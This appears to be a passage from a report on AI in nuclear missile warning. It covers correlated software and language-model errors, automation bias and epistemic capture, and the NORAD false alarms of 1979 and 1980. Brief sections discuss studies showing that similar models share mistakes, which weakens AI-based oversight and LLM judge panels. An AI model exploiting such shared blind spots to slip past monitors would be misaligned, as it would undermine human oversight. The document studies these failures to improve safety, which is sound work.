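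Dual phenomenology requires two warning channels to agree. This makes false alarms much rarer but roughly doubles the chance of missing an attack. A vote among three channels reduces both kinds of error, but if a shared cause can make the channels fail together, neither error rate falls much below one in 10,000.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers use N-version programming to create redundancy in software. People write several versions of a program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. The case for this method depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption on a task similar to missile warning, in which each program used simulated radar reflections to determine whether to launch an interceptor.

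Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 handled more than 99.9 per cent of the cases correctly. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

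About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to calculate the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student forgot one of these cases. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities, so working at separate sites did not prevent these overlaps.

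The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson warned that engineers who assumed the versions would fail independently could overestimate the reliability of N-version programming, but they did not conclude that the technique was useless.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programs can fail together even when their programmers never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers tend to have trouble with the same ones.

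For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. The average of θ over all inputs is the average failure rate of a single program. If two programmers are chosen at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is therefore the average of θ², which standard algebra splits into two terms:

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

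If two channels failed independently, the probability of both failing on the same input would be the square of their average failure probability. The variance in failure probability across inputs adds to that risk, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that on 99 per cent of events no program fails, and on the remaining 1 per cent each program has a 10 per cent chance of failing. Each program's overall failure rate is 0.001, as in the earlier example. Two programs fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is again one in 10,000.

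A third program would reduce this to one in 100,000. It helps much more here than in the earlier example, where the shared cause disabled every channel at once, because a hard input only makes each program more likely to fail. Three fully independent programs would still fail together far less often, only once in a billion events.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that a system had no safe state to return to when its programs failed, but some systems do. Knight and Leveson describe Swedish railway equipment near Gothenburg that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. The closest equivalent in nuclear warning is to wait, which is safe only if enough forces would survive a real attack.

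### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They asked 23 models to write the interceptor program in each of three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry test.

At least two programs failed on 429 of the million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using a different company's agent or a different language did not eliminate these shared failures.

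Combining programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for three programs deciding by majority. But one very poor program had accounted for over half of all the individual failures, and two better programs could easily outvote it. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but a trio still failed when two of its programs made the same mistake.

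### Do language models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues found that when two models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for random choices among the wrong answers. Across 349 models and another set of 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Errors were also correlated when 20 models rated how well job applicants' résumés matched job descriptions.

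Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture tended to make more similar errors. More accurate models also tended to do so, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. The comparison with random choices probably exaggerates how much the models have in common, because exam writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, and two students who had never met might choose the same one.

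Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes accuracy into account. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions, so frequent agreement does not mean that they make similar mistakes. The measure, called CAPA, is calculated as follows:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

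A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. A higher score means their mistakes are more alike. The calculation uses the probability each model gives to every possible answer, so it also accounts for confidence.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty did not explain the trend, and the researchers did not establish what did.

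These findings do not mean that better models fail together more often, because better models also make fewer mistakes. Two channels cannot both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is. A pair of new models might share a larger proportion of its errors than an older pair and still produce fewer joint errors.

### What happens in larger groups

Later researchers examined how much shared mistakes reduce the value of using several models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel of nine models was worth. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, their effective number is:

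n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would probably not all have been wrong on any.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that all would fail on only 2.3 per cent. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise comparison, but Chen also proved that two groups with identical pairwise correlations can differ in how often all their members fail together. Engineers who tested three warning channels only in pairs could therefore underestimate the chance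 of all three failing.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

Gorbett and colleagues found that using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. They had pairs drawn from 15 models judge the same claims. When they read each model's judgement from its internal activity, the error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The mixed pairs still jointly accepted 8.9 per cent of false claims, compared with 9.8 per cent for same-family pairs. With a different way of reading the models, the mixed pairs did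 slightly worse.

These models made so many errors that much of the overlap was coincidence, which greater diversity could not remove. Diversity might help more in a warning system with rare errors. If each channel had an error rate of 0.001, the same reduction in correlation would cut joint errors by about 28 per cent, but they would still be about 260 times as common as they would be if the channels failed independently.

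### From language models to missile sensors

None of these researchers tested software for infrared or radar data, and there is good reason to expect different results. The language models all read the same question, whereas a satellite and a radar observe different effects of a launch. Sunlight on high clouds might confuse an infrared sensor without producing any radar echo. Language models also learn from overlapping collections of public text, but developers could keep the training data for two military sensors separate.

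Correlated errors extend beyond text models. Goel and colleagues adapted their measure from one developed for image classifiers. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers models that interpret both pictures and text, and warns that a large family of similar models can have too much influence on a vote. The findings about language models are therefore a reason to test for correlated errors in warning software, but engineers cannot use them to estimate the beta factor for a satellite and a radar.

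Different physics protects the sensors themselves. A learned component works on the data after the sensors have collected it, so two channels can start out separate and become connected later. The possible connections include the following:

| Shared part | How it could produce the same error in both channels |
|---|---|
| Simulator | Both models learn from the same simulated attacks. If the simulated decoys behave unrealistically, both models may miss real missiles. |
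| Training data | Developers use old radar tracks to label satellite recordings. The satellite model then learns to repeat the radar's past mistakes. |
| Base model | Two teams adapt the same general image model to their sensors. A weakness in the original model survives in both versions. |
| Fusion layer | The software that combines the channels misreads a time stamp and matches an infrared flash with an unrelated radar track. |
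| Supplier | One company installs a faulty update in both channels, or an intruder enters both through that company's network. |

These are possibilities, and secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing which apply to American systems. Some arise from reasonable decisions, such as using one simulator for both models, which saves money and makes them easier to compare.

The fusion layer can make the warning channels less independent because its purpose is to connect them. If an infrared alert makes the radar software more likely to classify a faint echo as a missile, the radar might detect a real missile sooner, but its report would no longer be independent confirmation. Designers could preserve the check by having each channel record its own result before it receives the other's.

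A human reviewer is another channel, but a reviewer who sees only the combined output of the other channels may repeat its errors. Physical equipment can also fail together. In 1968, the bomber assigned to monitor the radar station at Thule crashed nearby and could have destroyed the station.

### How redundancy can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that extra guards could make a site less secure. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan explains the three ways Sagan thought this could happen.

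- Common-mode error. An added part can introduce a fault that disables the whole system. An extra engine may keep an aircraft flying if another stops, but it also adds another chance of a fire that destroys the aircraft. Among guards, the equivalent is a recruit who is secretly working for the attackers.
- Social shirking. People may take less care when they expect someone else to catch a mistake. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, but apparently nobody noticed that switches were upside down.
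- Overcompensation. People who feel safer may take more risks, as when drivers with seat belts go faster.

Adding an AI warning channel could improve safety less than expected, for three reasons. The channel would need network connections, which would give faults and intruders another way in. Engineers might accept a weakness in the radar software because they expected the satellite software to make up for it. Leaders who trusted the combined warning might rely more on launch on warning, offsetting the safety they had gained.

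Ghaffarzadegan used a computer simulation to test Sagan's ideas about guards. With common-mode error, security rose at first and then fell as the guard force grew. Shirking alone made extra guards less useful but did not reduce security, though it worsened the effect of common-mode error. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security either, but it left the site more vulnerable to infiltration. These results depend on the strength Ghaffarzadegan assigned to each effect, and there was little real data to base those values on.

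Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, made a similar criticism of Sagan's own calculations. In one of them, a single guard was 75 per cent effective and each additional guard took 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so six guards would be useless. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value. Total effectiveness then rose far above Sagan's peak and declined only slowly afterwards. With a 5 per cent reduction, it quickly approached 100 per cent and stayed there.

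Bunn added that a larger guard force can allow safeguards that a small one cannot, such as requiring two people for every critical task. A second warning channel can likewise expose faults that would go unnoticed in the first. Sagan had acknowledged that the arguments did not rule out a benefit from more guards. Bunn recommended collecting data from exercises with mock attackers to find out whether a particular site needed more guards.

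### Engineering and measuring diversity

Supporters of redundancy can apply Bunn's advice to software and test whether channels fail together. They can also deliberately make the channels different. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them, and suggested that software engineers might need similar techniques.

A warning system could use separate simulators, training data and suppliers for its channels, and include a simpler channel that uses written rules. Engineers could then run the same simulated events through every channel and record how often all of them got the same event wrong. They could also introduce a fault into a shared part, such as the clock, and count how many channels it affected.

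Researchers are developing better ways to measure diversity. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) presents a test of whether AI-written programs fail independently and applies it to 12 models and 224 programming problems. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) presents a way to predict which groups of models will fail together. This method could help engineers choose channels, but a group of models that rarely make the same mistake may still include poor ones.

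Measurement is much harder when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

Engineers would need to observe about three million unusual events without a joint false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that joint false alarms occur in fewer than one in a million such events. Knight and Leveson assumed that a radar might encounter one unusual event every ten minutes. At that rate, the trial would take about 57 years.

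Engineers could rule out a joint error rate above one in 10,000 by observing about 30,000 events, which would take about seven months. Such a trial could reveal a large shared cause of false alarms, but it could not show whether both channels might miss a large attack.

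## Whether a human check can stop a false warning

Engineers cannot run a trial long enough to prove that two warning channels will never fail together, so nuclear states also rely on people to catch errors. Human reviewers can fail too, like any other part of the system. Whether a reviewer stops a false warning depends on what they can see, what they know from other sources, what they are authorized to do and how much time they have.

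A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor measure of their value. Suppose warning software classifies 999 of every 1,000 events correctly. An officer who always agrees with it will also be right 999 times but will never correct a mistake. The rates at which the officer rejects false warnings and true ones are more useful measures.

### Petrov's reasons for doubt

Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a human in the loop usually have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was on duty at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system. Oko indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

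In interviews after the Cold War, Petrov said he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted Oko, which had entered service only the year before, and the ground radars had not detected anything. These reasons did not prove the warning false, because five missiles might have been the start of a larger attack, and the radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, several minutes after launch. Petrov later said that he had not been certain.

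People disagree about how close the incident came to war. Horowitz wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. Russia's mission to the United Nations rejected this view in 2006, when Petrov received an award in New York, saying that no launch decision could rest on a single warning system. Petrov had no authority to launch, and officers above him could have waited to see whether radar confirmed the warning. But they would have had only minutes, at a very tense time in the Cold War. Nobody can know whether someone else would have caught the error if Petrov hadn't.

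### The same evidence after AI has combined it

If software had combined the satellite and radar data into one assessment, Petrov's reasons for doubt might have been harder to see or easier to dismiss.

| Petrov's reason for doubt | How AI could weaken it | How designers could preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Only five missiles | The software offers a plausible explanation, such as an attempt to kill the country's leaders before the main attack. | Show the number of missiles and list harmless explanations too. |
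| A new system | Officers lose their doubts after years of accurate output. | Tell officers about known faults and about conditions that nobody has tested. |
| No radar confirmation | A single combined score hides the fact that the radars saw nothing. | Show each sensor's result, and whether a radar could have seen the missile yet. |

According to Petrov, Oko rated its own warning as highly reliable, but it could not explain its conclusion. A modern language model could write a fluent explanation that answered each of Petrov's doubts, even if the conclusion was wrong. Explanations can help a reviewer find a mistake, but research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) suggests that simplistic or mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

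### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten harder rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

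In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their minds. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The adviser was fictitious, and the researchers had randomly assigned correct and incorrect recommendations.

Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that people who know a little about AI may overestimate how well they understand it.

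However, changing an answer is not always a mistake. Participants had averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. Those who were better at the task relied less on the AI. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

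In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

| | Members of the public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
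| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Trials in which participants followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated rate of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Trials in which participants rejected correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. This is encouraging evidence about future officers, but it does not show how much of the difference came from their training, because the cadets volunteered, the army had already selected them, and they took the survey three years after the public did.

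Neither experiment tested serving warning officers or a real AI model that could argue for its answer. The advice participants received was wrong about half the time, whereas warning software would be right on almost every ordinary day. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Warning officers might therefore trust their software more than the participants did. But Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people become more cautious about algorithms when the stakes are high.

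The experiments also covered only one kind of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. Another kind is overlooking a problem because the software did not raise an alarm. In nuclear warning, this could mean missing a real attack.

### Rejecting a machine that is right

The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. In the West Point study, both groups apparently rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. If so, distrust of machines would be a bigger problem than too much trust.

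The reported size of this effect may be wrong. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, which makes about 519 trials with advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

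People have died both when a crew rejected a correct automated identification and when operators relied on a wrong one. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. In 2003, errors by the Patriot air defence missile's automated identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings.

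AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to follow an AI's nuclear advice blindly. The survey results offer some support, since people who had done well in practice relied less on AI. But the argument is about leaders, who receive a warning only after officers have assessed it. A confident leader might also dismiss software that had correctly identified a false alarm.

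### What training can change

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested. The comparison group from the public hardly responded to the description. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the cadets' trust more closely matched the adviser's reliability.

That habit is sensible if the description is accurate, but in the experiment the "thoroughly tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. Since nobody can fully simulate a large attack, officers need to know what the tests covered as well as whether the software passed.

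Training would probably be more useful if it included exercises in which the software gave a wrong answer with high confidence. Exercises in which the software was right and the officers' first impression was wrong would help them avoid the opposite error of rejecting a correct answer. Such training would have to continue after the software entered service, because people may lose skills they no longer use. Defense One (2026) reported concern among commanders about this loss of skill, but found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring it.

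### Epistemic capture

A well-trained officer can still miss a false warning if all the available evidence has passed through the same software. In his September 2026 speech, Shanahan distinguished automation bias from "epistemic capture", which he called "more insidious and potentially more dangerous". He warned that AI may shape what commanders believe, which suggests that automation bias affects how far a person trusts an output, while epistemic capture affects the information they would use to check it.

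Suppose an officer doubts a launch warning and asks for recent intelligence about the adversary. AI has selected and ranked the reports and written a summary. If the software treated the warning as true when it selected the reports, the summary will tend to support the warning. The officer has checked carefully but gained no independent evidence. Telling officers to be more sceptical of AI would not help much, because they may not know that AI selected the reports.

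National Defense University's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes AI as having a similar influence across US military networks, where it helps determine which data matter and how options reach commanders. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could also overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. The two problems could reinforce each other, because a leader with too much to read will depend more on a summary.

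Judgements about an enemy's intentions, which no sensor can measure, are especially hard to check. The Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* notes that the usual grounds for trusting AI, such as good data and successful validation, help least with such judgements.

Epistemic capture is a plausible risk, but these arguments do not show how common it is. It does not always happen. In the Chinese ship case of 2026, officials found the chatbot's error once they went back to the evidence behind the report.

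### AI as a second reader

AI could also help officers question a warning, for example through the launch comparisons and sensor monitoring that Agahi proposes. In 1983, a program that tracked the positions of the sun and the satellites might have flagged reflected sunlight as a likely explanation, giving Petrov a specific reason to doubt the warning.

A second reader of this kind would be most useful if it shared no data or training with the software that raised the alarm. Officers could record their own view before asking it for the strongest evidence against that view. This order matters because, as AI Frontiers points out, leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear.

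Designers would also have to decide whether the second reader could only recommend another check or could cancel a warning by itself. A mistaken objection would waste time in the first case and might hide a real attack in the second.

### Conditions for an independent check

A human check is most likely to stop a false warning if it meets the following conditions:

- Separate evidence. The reviewer can see what each sensor detected and records a first judgement before reading the AI's assessment.
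- Outside knowledge. The reviewer has a source that the software does not control, such as a direct line to the radar station, and understands how the equipment tends to fail.
- Authority. The reviewer can pause the process or report a malfunction without first getting permission from someone who knows less about the equipment. High-reliability theorists call this deference to expertise.
- Time. The reviewer has long enough to use the evidence. Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) were less worried about AI output that people had time to validate than about output meant for rapid decisions.
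- Tested performance. Exercises measure how often reviewers stop false warnings and how often they reject true ones.

These conditions can conflict. Checking separate sensor readings takes longer than reading a single score, and launching on warning might leave no time for a phone call. Giving people more authority to stop a false warning also gives them more chances to stop a true one by mistake.

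A rule requiring a human in the loop does not guarantee any of these conditions, because a person who simply approves the AI's conclusion might satisfy it. Governments also do not agree on what such a rule means. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found no shared understanding of "human-in-the-loop" or "human control".

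IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such software can contribute to unintended escalation "even where a human remains formally in control". Kahn and colleagues point out that an armed force could write procedures telling its staff to trust AI more than its accuracy justifies, so the cause need not be an individual officer's bias. An officer could follow those procedures perfectly and still pass on a false warning.

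## Why nuclear near-misses teach too little

Officers can prepare for a faulty warning only if their organisation has learned from earlier ones. In November 1979 and June 1980, NORAD's computers falsely reported large Soviet missile attacks. The military and Congress investigated, and many of their documents are now public, so outsiders can compare what went wrong with what the military changed.

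### November 1979: a simulated attack on the live display

On 9 November 1979 NORAD was testing a new computer system, 427M, when a simulated Soviet attack from the tests appeared on its live warning display. Test data had also caused the false warning at Moorestown in 1962.

Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the response to the president's national security adviser. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) fills in some details that Brown left out. The main command posts reacted as follows:

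- NORAD. Staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. They alerted the air defence forces, and ten fighters took off.
- The Pentagon's command centre. A senior duty officer called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president. The president's emergency command aircraft took off without him.
- Strategic Air Command. Like the Pentagon, it received some data directly from the sensors, and staff at both noticed within a minute that the warning did not fit. The command did not activate any nuclear-armed aircraft.

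NORAD's staff also began to see contradictions after about a minute. Their display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. The officers agreed in less than six minutes that the warning was false.

Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that missile crews went on higher alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft, but Brown told President Jimmy Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event, though he had a reason to reassure the president.

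According to the National Security Archive, the simulation was already running as a test when it crossed into the live display. Wright repeats the popular story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the Archive calls a similar version in the press a distortion. Nobody found out exactly how the simulation reached the display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that a review board could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

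Brown banned staff from connecting the test computer to the main system unless they warned everyone concerned. The Air Force then built a separate test centre away from NORAD's headquarters for $16 million. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm but was refused the money.

### June 1980: twos in place of zeros

The next alarms came from a feature meant to make the system more reliable. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. US senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the alarms for the Armed Services Committee, reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that a faulty chip in the device that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos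 at random.

On 28 May, the display at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. A backup command centre in Maryland briefly showed 9,000, a number that stray twos would not produce. Nobody raised the alert, but NORAD began looking for the cause.

The fault returned at about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June. The timings below come from the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a report from Brown to Carter, and from Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper.

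| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. |
| Under 2 | The command orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. |
| 6 | Its display shows 2,020 missiles. |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles. The duty officer calls a missile display conference, the lowest of the three levels. |
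| About 24 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference. |
| About 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 32–33 | The conference ends, and Strategic Air Command ends its alert. |

Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post had decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. NORAD's own display never showed an attack, because it received its information by another route. NORAD therefore had good evidence that the warning was false, but its staff could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

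The alert still lasted over half an hour. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the higher conference to end the incident by letting everyone know there was no attack. But that level of conference also triggered preparations for war, which is why the Pacific aircraft took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. This is a clear example of the unplanned interactions Perrow described, whereas the faulty chip alone looks more like a component failure.

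NORAD then installed software to detect the error if it recurred and ran its computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce it. The error came back on the afternoon of 6 June, but the new software did not recognise it at once. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the backup centre's showed 2,020. Bomber crews again started their engines, although everyone had seen false data from the same system three days earlier. The conference ended within about four minutes, but Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert.

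### Which fixes worked

After 6 June, NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It also made more lasting changes:

- The messages that checked the lines no longer looked like attack warnings.
- A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending, and an alarm sounded if a real warning went out.
- New programs checked that each message matched the data it was supposed to contain.
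- Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

Changing the message format was a particularly good fix because it made a false attack warning less likely whichever part failed, so it did not depend on identifying the faulty chip. The separate test centre removed the main route by which simulated data could reach the live system. Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the changes should prevent both kinds of false alarm.

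NORAD launched fighters in November but not in June, which suggests some learning even between the two episodes. Warning failures continued after 1980, but according to Bruce Blair, whom the National Security Archive cites, they did not trigger alert measures. If so, the military had become better at stopping false warnings from spreading, as high-reliability theory predicts. But GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony to Congress in 1985, noted that false events had not stopped, although NORAD had addressed the known problems.

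But most of these lessons were specific. The measures Brown described in November dealt with test data and the launch of aircraft, and did not lead NORAD to check whether its outgoing messages could be wrong for some other reason.

### Sagan's barriers to learning

Sagan argued that organisations have trouble learning from near-misses even when their members want to. One barrier is ambiguous feedback, meaning that an event does not show clearly what caused it or how dangerous it was. NORAD could not reproduce the 1979 failure, and in July 1980 Brown told Carter that the suspected chip had not failed again in tests either. NORAD also had little history to compare the events with. Its staff estimated that computer or communications faults produced false information two or three times a year, but they had kept no record of these incidents before June 1980.

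Blaming one part or person can make a complicated event seem simple. The 1980 alarms are often attributed to a 46-cent chip and the 1979 alarm to a careless technician, as in *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine. These explanations imply that the organisation only has to replace a part or retrain someone. But Borning pointed out that the messages sent in 1980 had none of the standard protections against errors, so a single bad chip could do far more damage than it should have. Engineers did correct this, so blaming the chip seems to have distorted the public account more than it distorted the repairs.

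Units that guard their independence may also resist advice. Eight contractors and four Air Force offices shared the work on 427M. In 1977 an independent review group recommended a single contracting manager, but the Air Force division that controlled many of the contracts rejected the idea. The GAO warned in 1978 that the computers NORAD had to use were inadequate. According to later GAO testimony, the Air Force did not act effectively on the advice and accepted the system in September 1979, two months before the first alarm. Hart and Goldwater found no evidence that divided management caused the June alarms, so the episode is better evidence of ignored advice than of what caused them.

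Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, see the same pattern in disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They reject the idea that such events are freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions, because people often knew about the hazards and their organisations failed to act. The November alarm supports their view, since NORAD had recognised the danger of testing on the live system. The June alarms fit it less well. Someone could have foreseen that a line check might turn into an attack warning, but the published investigations mention no one who did.

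Secrecy keeps lessons from people who could use them. Brown promised Carter in June 1980 to be "brutally honest internally" while making repairs "with a minimum of publicity", because further incidents might weaken confidence in the American deterrent. This honesty did not extend to the whole government, and the US State Department (1980) had to ask the Pentagon to inform it directly of future incidents. The Pentagon said it would not have disclosed the failures without leaks to the press, and the resulting publicity led to the Senate investigation.

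Some of the evidence stayed secret for decades. The public did not learn of the 28 May alarm until 2012. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memorandum on the repairs, was declassified in January 2025 with a passage still removed. Secrecy also extends to accidents with the weapons themselves. In a review of a book by Eric Schlosser, Blair (2014) describes a document Schlosser obtained that lists at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968.

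The last barrier to learning is the habit of treating a near-miss as proof of safety. Brown told Carter that the November alarm gave "considerable reassurance", because the system had corrected its errors before they spread. He also wrote that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated". He meant a recurrence caused by test data, and no later alarm is known to have had that cause, but a different fault produced three more false warnings within seven months. Brown then told Carter that his confidence in the computers had weakened and that the situation was very serious. Yet a week later, in *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) recommended telling the press that human safeguards would "catch all" false alerts.

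Brown's reassurance had some basis, because independent sensor data exposed the error in both episodes, as the designers had intended. But the sensors were detecting no missile launches either time. Sagan asked what would have happened if a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the alarms or if a political crisis had been under way.

In peacetime, a false alarm was unlikely to coincide with the detection of a possible threat. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences in 1979 about detections of possible threats to North America. If each lasted ten minutes and they occurred at random, the chance of one overlapping with a half-hour false alarm was about 0.6 per cent. In a crisis, missile activity might be more frequent, and officers might be more inclined to believe a warning.

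### How AI could help or hinder investigators

AI could make the feedback from near-misses more ambiguous. A language model may answer the same question differently each time because it chooses words partly at random. Its answer may also depend on documents that have since changed. If nobody saved a record of the random choices and the original documents, investigators might be unable to reproduce an error, as NORAD was in 1979.

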